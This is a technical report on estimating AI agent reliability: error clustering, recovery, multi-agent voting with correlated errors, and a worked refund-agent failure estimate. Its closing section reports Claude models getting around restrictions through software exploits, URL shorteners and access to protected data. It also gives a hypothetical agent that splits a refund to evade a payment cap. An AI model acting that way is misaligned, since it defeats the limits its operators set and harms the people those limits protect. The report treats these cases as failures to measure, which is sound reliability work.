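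Predictors that examined the run itself did little better at first. They scored 0.54 after five turns and 0.65 after twenty for coding agents built on Llama 3 models, but stayed at about 0.5 throughout for agents built on the stronger Qwen3-Coder. Much of the apparent early warning in pooled data therefore just reflects task difficulty.

Some clustering remains within tasks. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, looking for tool calls that departed from the set successful runs share. One such departure raised the chance of another on the next call by 22.7 percentage points. Successful and failed runs did not differ measurably in the first half of the run, which fits the weak early predictions. But a departure isn't always an error, and two in a row might both follow from one bad plan.

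The effect of context growth needs to be tested separately from that of inherited errors. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models on synthetic tasks and found that mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. Hard tasks alone wouldn't cause this fall, since both figures come from the same runs. Inherited errors could, because one task involves tracking account balances, and a wrong balance stays wrong even if every later calculation is right.

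Mittal also repeated tasks with the same number of steps but a shortened history. Success fell faster as tasks got longer than it did with the full history, and Mittal concluded that the number of steps causes the decline rather than context length. But shortening the history also removed earlier work that the agent may have needed. Deleting old turns helped on the running sum, where the agent needed none of them, and longer lists of numbers lowered accuracy in Zhao's arithmetic experiment. The effect of a longer context probably depends on what it contains.

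| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs pooled across tasks | nothing | all three explanations |
| Repeated runs of one task by one model | differences in task difficulty | earlier errors, context growth, a bad plan |
| Same steps with a shorter context | context growth, if the agent doesn't need the deleted text | earlier errors |
| Planted errors compared with correct or neutral text of equal length | task difficulty and context growth | the damage a real error does outside the context |

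Only the last design directly measures whether earlier errors cause later ones. A deployer can extend it by also setting up the damage an error would cause, for example by starting the refund agent with the wrong customer's order already open.

### Does clustering make long tasks fail more?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks. The average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take people up to five minutes and 52.1% on tasks that take them at least two hours. They argue that success falls faster than independent errors would predict because errors are positively correlated, since a confused agent tends to stay confused.

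If the average error rate stays the same, correlation has the opposite effect on a task that needs every step to be right, as in the earlier two-step example. At the TRAVERSE rates for software, an agent errs 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, so it gets about 4.8% of steps wrong in the long run. Its chance of completing 28 steps without an error is 0.97^28, or 43%. If errors were independent, with the same 4.8% average rate, the chance would be about 25%.

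The evidence that success rates fall faster than independent errors would predict is also weak. Khanal and colleagues assumed that long tasks, which take people 30 to 120 minutes, have about four times as many steps as short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it should have succeeded on 0.758^4, or 33%, of long ones. It succeeded on only 22.2%, but that is the rate the same formula gives if long tasks have 5.4 times as many steps. The benchmark's human times are a poor guide to step counts, since some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. Even with the factor of four, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts.

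Khanal and colleagues also report that as tasks got longer, more runs failed before completing the first part. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that the longer tasks were harder from the start, in which case the prefix assumption from the previous section fails.

If every error is fatal, self-conditioning can't make the success rate fall faster than (1 − p)^N, because the task has already failed before it can cause any further errors. A steeper decline must then have another cause, such as a first-error rate that rises during the run or longer tasks with harder steps. If the agent can recover from errors, self-conditioning can matter, because each further error makes recovery harder.

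### Is it better to prevent errors or to recover from them?

A small model can include recovery. At each step, the run is on track, contains an uncorrected error, or has failed for good. Three probabilities govern the changes:

- **q** is the chance that a step introduces an error when the run is on track.
- **r** is the chance that the agent corrects an existing error at the next step.
- **b** is the chance that an existing error becomes an irreversible failure at the next step.

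For a refund agent, q might be the chance of opening the wrong order, r the chance of noticing that the customer's name doesn't match, and b the chance of sending the payment. If the agent neither notices the mismatch nor sends the payment, the error remains. The task succeeds if the run is on track after the last step.

Given enough time, the agent corrects a share r/(r + b) of its errors, and the rest become failures. If it makes errors rarely and resolves them quickly, then

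success over N steps ≈ e^(−N × q × b/(r + b))

The table gives exact results for 100 steps with q = 0.02 and b = 0.1, and with either q halved or r doubled. With q = 0.02 and no recovery, the success rate would be 13%.

| Recovery rate r | Share of errors corrected | Success | With q halved | With r doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 20% | 20% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 36% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 66% | 81% | 79% |

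Halving q always halves the rate of fatal errors. Doubling r divides that rate by (2r + b)/(r + b), which is less than 2. This is almost as good as halving q if the agent usually recovers from its errors, but it lowers the rate only slightly if the agent seldom recovers, because most errors still become failures.

Equal proportional changes may not be equally difficult, though. The agent in the top row would need to raise its recovery rate r sixfold, from 2.5% to 15% per step, to gain about as much as it would from halving q. A clearer error message might be enough to do that, while halving an already low error rate could require a better model. The software agents' recoveries suggest that feedback from tests can make a large difference.

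The deployer can also reduce b by delaying actions that can't be undone. In the middle row, halving b raises success to 49%, about the same as doubling r. The refund agent could prepare the payment but send it only after finishing its other steps, which would give it more time to notice a wrong order. This helps only if the agent checks the order again before sending the payment.

To measure r and b, the deployer can rerun the agent from a saved state just after a known error and count corrections and failures at each step. A single average for r could be misleading, because an error that triggers a message is much easier to correct than a silent one, such as GPT-5's use of the wrong folder. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while unsuccessful attempts lasted 12. The errors that remain after several steps are mostly the difficult ones, so the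 deployer should measure r separately for visible and silent errors.

The model also assumes that a corrected error doesn't affect later actions. The experiments with inserted failures suggest that it can, because the failed turns stay in the context and can raise q for the rest of the run. Wang, An and colleagues found that deleting one failed turn from an agent's history raised its success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, though some of that gain came from the shorter context. A deployer who deletes failed turns should keep a short note of what failed so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

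## Whether a second agent catches the first one's errors

Agents often miss their own mistakes, especially when no error message follows, so a deployer may add a second agent to check the work, or several agents to vote on it. The arithmetic is tempting. If three agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

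3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three agents each err independently with probability 0.05, their majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time, a seventh of one agent's error rate. Five agents would lower this to 0.12%, and 13 agents to about one in a million. The benefit shrinks if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

### A system that assumes independence

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this calculation. It splits a job into small actions, and five agents running on cheap models from different companies attempt each one. Software groups the answers by meaning and chooses from the largest group. If no group has at least 60% of the answers, the system adds agents, up to 13. The team reports that this cuts the error rate per action from 5% to 3.4 in a million, the "Six Sigma" target from manufacturing.

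The calculation treats runs with different random seeds as independent. But Patel and colleagues also measured the correlation between agents' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the agents always err together. It was 0.42 for runs of one model, 0.18 with more random sampling, and about 0.08 across model families. Their paper gives a limit on the voting error for a correlation of ρ:

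voting error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (voting error if independent) + ρ × p

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the limit is 0.4%, more than a thousand times the reported rate. For 13 agents, the formula guarantees the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. The paper gives the largest tolerable correlation as about 0.99 because of an algebra mistake. The true error rate could be well under 0.4%, but showing that it is as low as 3.4 in a million would take about 880,000 actions without an error.

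### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well on suitable steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got all of them right. Separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, handled each move, and each call included only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.

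MAKER sampled answers for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If votes are independent, each is wrong with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree, then the wrong answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the chance of getting every move right is practically zero with one vote per move, about 35% if the winning move must lead by two votes, and 99.9% if it must lead by three.

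Several features of the puzzle made its steps suitable for voting. The prompt gave a strategy that determined every move, so the model only had to follow a rule, without making judgments. Each step had one right answer, and software could compare answers exactly. The current position contained everything that mattered from earlier moves, so the prompt did not grow during the task, and the error rate stayed about the same as the team added disks. The right answer was also the most common one at every step. Voting favors the most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, more votes make the error more likely.

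For the refund agent, calculating an amount from a price and a fixed rule resembles a MAKER step, but deciding whether a chipped kettle is "damaged" does not, because most of the votes could come from the same misreading of the policy.

Some errors coincided even in this puzzle. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the run. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the overlap, because they often came from reasoning that had already gone wrong. One move still needed 18 votes, where two wrong answers kept recurring. In the published examples of both, the model mistakes the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. The two answers propose the same move but record the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted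 them separately, which split the votes for the wrong move.

### Independent programmers, shared failures

Long before language models, engineers had reason to doubt that errors are independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of separately written programs, the shortcut that Butler and Finelli later rejected. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs.

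Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown a year earlier how this could happen without any contact between the programmers. If some inputs are harder than others for everyone, then

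chance that two versions both fail = p² + variance of the failure probability across inputs

Because some tasks are harder than others, an agent's hazard can appear to fall as tasks get longer, and separate agents are more likely to fail on the same tasks.

### How often language models share errors

Language models may have a lot in common, including much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so over 99% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, so upgrading both an agent and its checker may reduce errors without making the remaining ones more independent.

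Three studies measured correlation on the same scale as Patel and colleagues. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models on two sets of questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers called probes that read a model's internal activations.

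| Study | Same model or family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The tasks differ too much to compare one row with another. Within each row, a second model from another family makes errors somewhat more independent of the first model's, but the gain is modest except in Patel's results. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. If two agents have equal error rates, the correlation between their errors equals the degree of dependence *a* in THERP's equations, so most of the values lie between THERP's moderate and high levels.

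For agents with different error rates, Gorbett and colleagues use

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula shows that a lower correlation may not help much, because a checker from another model family can make more errors even if they are less correlated with the first agent's. In tests, pairing models across families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different kind of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

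Kohli converted the correlations into an effective number of votes, using the same formula that gives the effective sample size for repeated runs. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so agreement might be stronger evidence of a correct answer on tasks with clear answers.

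Combining models can reduce accuracy. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on the mixed questions and 10 points less accurate on the harder ones, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were about equally accurate, three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The error correlation was 0.42 between those different models and 0.80 between samples from the same model.

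### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to include shared failures in a calculation. The beta-factor model of common-cause failure assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures strike all the copies at once, and that the rest are independent. (This β is unrelated to the one in METR's curve.) For three voting agents, the chance of a shared failure is c = βp, and each agent's remaining error probability is q = (p − c)/(1 − c). The majority is then wrong with probability

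c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³)

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, c is 0.005 and q is 0.045, so the vote fails 1.1% of the time instead of 0.7%. At β = 0.3, it fails 1.9% of the time.

| Agents voting | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.09% | 1.86% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 0.50% | 1.50% |

Three agents are still much better than one, but the error rate cannot fall below βp, however many agents vote. At β = 0.3, going from three agents to thirteen lowers it only from 1.9% to 1.5%.

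As with THERP's dependence levels, shared failures matter more when errors are rare. If each agent errs once in 1,000 actions, three independent agents would produce a wrong majority about 3 times in a million. If all three agents share 10% of their errors (β = 0.1), that rises to about 102 times in a million, and at β = 0.3 it rises to about 301.

When errors are rare, β is close to the correlation between two agents' errors, but using a measured correlation as β can underestimate how often a vote fails. Suppose 10% of refund decisions are hard, with a 41% error rate, and the rest have a 1% error rate. The average is again 5%, and the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.30, even if their errors are independent on any given refund. But a vote of three fails 3.7% of the time, twice the beta-factor estimate. This is because two of the three agents are often wrong on hard cases when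 the third is right, and two wrong votes are enough for the vote to fail.

Chen proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. In a larger test, all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%, compared with about 2% predicted from the pairwise correlations). A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so some of the 17 may be grading errors. The safest approach for a deployer is to run the three agents on the same graded cases and count how often the majority is wrong.

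### Errors that come from upstream

Voting also can't correct an error that every voter receives from an earlier agent. In the hazard-code system that Tunctürk and colleagues studied, a research agent finds a substance's official web page, a capture agent turns the page into images, and a safety agent reads the hazard codes from them. The team replaced the safety agent with three agents running on different models, and a program kept each code that at least two of them reported.

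Their fault model resembles a fault tree, but it uses each agent's range from HIP-LLM instead of a single failure probability. The team calculates the system's failure probability at the bottom and top of these ranges for each type of input, then averages over the mix of inputs. The program that counts the votes can fail too, with probability v:

system failure = v + (1 − v) × (chance that at least two agents fail)

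With v = 0.001, the estimate for the voting system was 3.6% to 6.2%. The estimates for single models were 0.05% to 3.6% for the best, 8.2% to 12.6% for the middle one, and 34% to 38% for the weakest. Voting therefore protected against choosing a poor model but did not clearly beat the best one. With v = 0.05, the voting system's estimate rose to 8.3% to 10.8%, which removed most of its advantage over the middle model.

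In the recorded runs, the three-agent vote corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which one agent failed. The only wrong result came when a server error removed one answer and the other two agents disagreed about a code. But the best model made no errors in the same 90 trials, so using it alone would have been slightly better.

The team models common causes of failure with a beta-factor applied to the best agent's failure probability. Even if all of that agent's failures are shared, the top of the system's range rises only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The change is small partly because the method leaves out causes that affect only the two weaker agents, even though such a cause would be enough to decide the vote.

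All these tests used saved copies of the correct pages, so they measured only the reading stage. In real use, the research agent might open the page for the wrong substance. All three safety agents could then report the same wrong codes, and their agreement would make the result look more trustworthy.

Suppose the earlier stages go wrong 2% of the time, and each safety agent independently misreads 5% of pages. If the vote fails whenever a majority of safety agents misread the page, the system fails 6.9% of the time with one safety agent, 2.7% with three and 2.0% with 13. To get below 2%, the deployer has to catch errors in the earlier stages, for example by checking that the name on the page matches the requested substance. Running a separate search for each safety agent could also help, if the searches don't all make the same mistake.

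### When agents share the checking

The calculations so far assume that each agent works as carefully in a team as alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found evidence against this. They compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same Claude model: a manager that divided up the work and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient within $1,000. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

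With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer therefore can't predict a team's performance from tests of one agent or from the same team's results on another task.

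The teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. Across the five models, accounting for these three behaviors reduced the estimated gap from 24 points to 4.

This doesn't prove that less checking caused the gap. The researchers did not assign the behaviors at random, and the language model that labeled them knew how each run had turned out. The same behaviors explained much less of the gap on the news task. Each coder also had instructions for only one part of the program, so the division of work may matter more than the presence of other agents. Adding a checker might have less effect on how carefully an agent works if that agent still has the whole task.

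Adding reviews by dedicated agents, other coders or the manager did not reliably close the gap. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The most effective change was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file.

Human reliability analysts have long given extra human checkers limited credit. In the 1983 edition of the THERP handbook, a person checking routine work against written materials misses an error with probability 0.1. A second checker misses it with probability 0.5, and analysts give no credit for further checkers. If the first check leaves an error rate of 0.001, the second lowers it only to 0.0005. A second checker who was independent and as good as the first would lower it to 0.0001.

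Some newer proposals leave out this caution. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) estimates the benefit of an AI assistant in a laboratory by multiplying miss rates. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the assistant misses 30%, together they miss 6%. Radpour acknowledges that their errors become correlated when the researcher defers to the assistant. With a correlation of 0.3, Gorbett's formula gives a combined miss rate of 11.5%.

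People may still be more independent of one another than models are. On the same sentences the nine models judged, Kohli estimated that ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison is biased in people's favor because the majority human answer also defined the correct answer.

THERP's values for checkers estimate only how often a checker misses an error. In the sepsis task, the agents doing the original work also tested less, so adding a checker could mean that more errors reach the checker. Suppose a checker misses 30% of an agent's errors, but the agent's error rate doubles from 1% to 2% because it leaves the testing to the checker. The final error rate is 0.6%, not the 0.3% predicted by testing the two separately. The deployer should measure the agent's error rate again with the checker in place.

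## A worked estimate for one agent

The refund agent from the earlier sections is simple enough for a complete estimate of how often it makes a wrong payment. All its numbers below are illustrative, and measurements of real agents are cited by source.

A payment is wrong if the policy doesn't allow it, the amount is incorrect, or it refunds the wrong order. Refusing a valid refund is also a failure, but it needs its own estimate because no money goes out.

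### Listing the actions and counting opportunities

The agent reads the request, looks up the order, applies the policy and issues the payment. It can misapply the policy by approving a refund the customer isn't owed or by miscalculating the amount. These two mistakes have different causes, so the estimate counts them separately and covers five kinds of error across the four steps.

An HRA analyst would draw up this list from the written procedure and a walk through the job, but an evaluator can take it from recorded runs. Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, used language models to assign one of 24 labels to each action in retail customer-service runs. The models recorded 4,058 actions in 244 runs, or about 17 per run. A single message could contain two actions, such as presenting the available products and asking the customer to authorize a change, so counting messages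 would miss some opportunities for error. Two labeling passes agreed closely, but nobody compared the labels with human ones, and both passes could share the same mistakes.

For the refund estimate, we need to count only the occasions when a mistake could change the payment. For simplicity, we assume that each request has one such occasion for each of the five kinds of error.

The evaluator also needs a rule for marking an action wrong. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) compares an agent's tool calls with a reference list and counts a missing or unnecessary call as an error. This strict rule suits the payment call. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also marks every later step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects it. Under that rule, opening the wrong order could count as three errors: the lookup, the policy decision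 and the payment. An estimate that adds up the causes of wrong payments should count only the lookup.

Automated graders may need a narrower question than "was this step wrong?" In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), the reviewing model tended to mark every step incorrect unless it also had to say whether the step was critical. For refunds, the grader can check whether the mistake would change the payment if left uncorrected. Checking whether the run succeeded can't replace this check, because *CUARewardBench* (2025) includes successful runs with bad actions and failed runs with good ones.

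### Error rates under normal conditions

For each kind of error, an HRA analyst would choose the most similar entry in a table, such as THERP's general value of 0.003. The evaluator can instead count errors in the agent's runs. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 different requests with a complete policy and clear tool output. It misreads 6 requests, opens 4 wrong orders, approves 10 refunds it should refuse, and gets 10 amounts wrong. It makes no mistakes in the payment call itself, so the Jeffreys adjustment gives that error a rate of 0.5/2,001, or 0.025%.

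Most of the errors in these invented counts occur in the policy step, roughly as published data suggest. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators identified the decisive mistake in 400 failed customer-service runs. Of these mistakes, 61% were in reasoning rather than in planning, carrying out an action, reading a result or checking. About half of all the decisive mistakes conflicted with the task's instructions, and nearly all the others conflicted with something the agent had already learned, such as a tool's output.

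### Adjusting for two conditions

The earlier factorial experiment tested eligibility decisions with a missing policy clause, with ambiguous output from the lookup tool, and with both. Suppose half the errors in each group were wrong approvals. The deployer's logs show how often each combination occurs.

| Conditions (illustrative) | Share of requests | Wrong approvals in 2,000 tests | Contribution to the average |
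|---|---|---|---|
| Complete policy, clear output | 85% | 10 (0.5%) | 0.425% |
| Complete policy, ambiguous output | 8% | 30 (1.5%) | 0.12% |
| Missing clause, clear output | 5% | 40 (2%) | 0.10% |
| Missing clause, ambiguous output | 2% | 200 (10%) | 0.20% |
| All requests | 100% | | 0.845% |

An analyst using SPAR-H would take a multiplier for each condition from the manual and judge how often the conditions occur. Here the evaluator has measured how much the conditions affect errors and how often they occur, so the estimate needs no multipliers. The 2% of requests with both conditions produce almost a quarter of the wrong approvals. A fuller test would also measure how the conditions affect the other kinds of error.

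### Adding self-correction and a checker

An HRA analyst decides how much credit to give for recovery, but here the evaluator can restart the agent just after an error and count how often it corrects the error before paying.

Published averages are a poor substitute for this test. Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, and the agents later repaired 205 of them, or 54%. If the refund agent repaired 54% of all errors made before its payment call, it would make 88 wrong payments per 10,000 requests before any check. But failed runs may not be typical, and visible errors are easier to correct than silent ones. Using separate recovery rates for each kind of error gives 139 wrong payments per 10,000 requests.

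A second model then checks each proposed payment. An analyst would choose one of THERP's five levels for the dependence between the agent and the checker. The evaluator can run the checker on errors the agent made and count how many it misses. The check happens before the payment call, so it can't catch mistakes in the call itself, such as paying twice.

| Error (illustrative) | Rate per request | Share the agent leaves uncorrected | Share the checker misses | Wrong payments per 10,000 requests |
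|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the request | 0.30% | 50% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Opens the wrong order | 0.20% | 25% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Approves a refund that isn't owed | 0.845% | 90% | 50% | 38.0 |
| Gets the amount wrong | 0.50% | 80% | 20% | 8.0 |
| Makes a mistake in the payment call | 0.025% | 100% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Total | 1.87% | | | 52 |

The estimate is therefore 52 wrong payments per 10,000 requests, or about 0.5%. Almost three-quarters of them are wrong approvals, because the agent seldom notices these errors and the checker often misreads the policy in the same way.

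The total also assumes that the checker keeps working. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tire. A checker that starts approving everything after a model update is a hidden failure, since refunds continue to go out as usual. A month of 10,000 requests would then produce 139 wrong payments instead of 52. The deployer can detect this by regularly sending the checker a few payments known to be wrong.

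### How much independence changes the answer

Suppose the checker misses 10% of errors in general. The table applies THERP's five dependence levels to that figure and compares the resulting estimates with the measured result.

| Relation between the agent's and checker's errors (illustrative) | Wrong payments per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Independent | 16 |
| Low dependence | 22 |
| Moderate dependence | 34 |
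| High dependence | 77 |
| Complete dependence | 139 |
| Measured for each kind of error | 52 |

Assuming independence makes the estimate about three times too low. An analyst who rejected independence would still have to choose a level of dependence. The available levels give estimates from 22 to 139, and none is very close to 52.

The other independence assumptions matter less here, so most of the effort spent on measuring dependence should go to the checker. Multiplying the separate effects of the two conditions, and assuming that they occur together only by chance, lowers the total from 52 to 47. Adding up the five kinds of error assumes that no two occur in the same refund. If they overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 38.

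### The uncertainty range

An HRA analyst would take the uncertainty bounds from THERP's tables. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each input, because data on harm from AI are scarce. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws every input at random from its range and recalculates the result. For the refund agent, the ranges can come from counts.

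Suppose the deployer measured recovery and the checker's misses on about 250 wrong approvals and 100 errors of each of the other kinds. The 95% range for the total is then about 38 to 70 wrong payments per 10,000 requests. About half of the variance comes from the wrong approvals under normal conditions, where the agent made only 10 errors, so more tests there would narrow the range the most.

The same calculation with an independent checker gives a range of about 10 to 28, which doesn't overlap with the other range. A Monte Carlo range accounts for uncertainty about the inputs but not about the structure of the calculation, so a narrow range can still exclude the right answer.

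The simulation also assumes that errors in the inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters and call this "rarely justified". The refund estimate has 16 measured rates, so 120 pairs of rates could be linked. For example, a lenient grader would lower all the error counts together. If the grader misses a fifth of every kind of error, the true total is 65 instead of 52, and more random draws would not reveal the difference.

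### Predicting results before running them

A deployer can test the estimate by writing down predicted failure rates for new types of task and new conditions before running the agent on them. For example, they could predict the rate for three-item refunds. The estimate so far covers one-item refunds, which have 52 wrong payments per 10,000 requests, 46 of them from the policy step. Suppose the deployer has also studied two-item refunds and found that a wrong payment for one item is followed by a wrong payment for the next 30% of the time. If each item's outcome depends only on the previous item's, as in THERP, each extra item adds about 70% of 46, or 32. The prediction for three items is 52 + 32 + 32 = 116 per 10,000 requests.

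This prediction implies 58 wrong payments in 5,000 three-item requests. The expected number would be 26 if three-item refunds failed as often as one-item refunds, and 72 if the items were independent. The test would easily distinguish 58 from 26, but not reliably from 72.

A stronger alternative is to extrapolate from whole-task results. The total failure rates are 52 for one item and 84 for two, and a straight line through them also predicts 116 for three, so the deployer would have gained nothing by studying the separate actions. A useful test therefore includes tasks for which there is no trend to extend, such as exchanges. In an exchange, the agent reads the request, finds the order and applies the policy as it does for a refund, but then arranges a shipment. Whole-task results for refunds are a poor guide to how often this will fail. The separate error rates cover every action except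 the shipment call, which the deployer can test by itself.

New conditions can come from existing benchmarks. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which extends the customer-service benchmark τ-bench with simulated users who have different personalities. The deployer could estimate error rates with ordinary τ-bench users and use them to predict the results with the new ones. But τ-trait has only 120 retail tasks, so an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would probably have no failures. The comparison would work only for a much less reliable agent.

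The deployer should check how many results fall within the predicted ranges, whether the predictions rank the tasks correctly, and how far off the predictions typically are. Kirwan's standard, an estimate within a factor of 10 of the true value, would be too loose. If the true value were 52 per 10,000, the independent estimate of 16 and the measured estimate of 52 would both pass. Yet in 5,000 held-out one-item requests, we would expect 8 wrong payments under the first estimate and 26 under the second, a difference that is easy to detect.

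### The case for measuring whole tasks

The simpler method is to run the agent and checker together on many requests and count the wrong payments. If 52 of 10,000 requests result in wrong payments, the 95% range is about 39 to 68 per 10,000, nearly the same as for the full calculation. The count includes the effect of every dependence between errors, so nobody has to choose a dependence level or decide where one action ends and the next begins.

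Grading is also easier, because a program can do it without knowing which step went wrong. *Counsel* (2026) explains that τ-bench compares the final state of the shop's database with a known correct state and checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information. Finding the step that went wrong is much harder. The best automated method that Qi and colleagues tested identified the decisive mistake in only 53% of failed customer-service runs.

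Repeated runs can also show which tasks are unreliable. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 50 runs of each of 200 customer-service tasks with three models. Depending on the model, 94 to 123 tasks had both successes and failures. A deployer can find these tasks without step labels and might then compare their successful and failed runs.

The calculation based on separate actions needs less computing than testing whole tasks to the same precision. At 17 actions per run, testing 8,000 single decisions takes about as much computing as 470 full runs. With the other tests, the whole estimate might take as much as 3,000 full runs. Using that much computing on whole tasks would find about 16 wrong payments and give a range of 30 to 87 per 10,000. The per-action estimate has a narrower range, but that range depends on the list of errors being complete, and people have to design the tests and check the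 labels. A deployer who only wants the rate of wrong payments on the agent's current mix of requests should measure it directly.

### When splitting the task is worth the cost

Rare but severe errors are the clearest reason to study actions separately. The agent made no mistakes in 2,000 payment calls, which rules out only error rates above about 0.15%. To rule out rates above 0.01%, the deployer needs 30,000 payment calls without an error. Replaying only the payment calls would cost about a seventeenth as much as running 30,000 complete refunds, though the calls should come from many different refunds.

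Separate rates also help when familiar actions appear in a new combination. A deployer that adds exchanges or three-item refunds can use existing measurements to decide whether the new task is safe enough for a trial. It should then replace the prediction with a direct count from the first live requests.

The estimate is also useful for deciding where to put checks. The table below compares changes to the refund agent.

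| Change (illustrative) | Wrong payments per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| Halve the rate of wrong amounts | 48 |
| Add the missing policy clause | 41 |
| Halve the checker's misses on wrong approvals | 33 |

Writing one clause prevents more wrong payments than halving the agent's calculation errors would, and it probably costs less than either of the other changes. The deployer could not have identified this repair from a whole-task failure rate, but could have found it by reading the failed runs, which may be enough for a small system. The calculation is more useful when there are several possible repairs and testing each one on complete tasks would be expensive.

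### Working around a restriction

The estimate covers mistakes in actions the agent was supposed to take. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described a different kind of failure. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data protected by a token or fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, the model couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The models were doing ordinary tasks such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

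The refund agent could do something similar. Suppose the payment tool blocks refunds above $200, and the policy is to send larger ones to a human. A customer is owed $350, and the agent makes two payments of $175. It has read the request, found the order and calculated the amount correctly, and the tool accepts both calls. None of the five rows in the estimate includes this failure. Splitting the refund also defeats the rule meant to prevent large wrong payments, unless the rule limits the total for each order.

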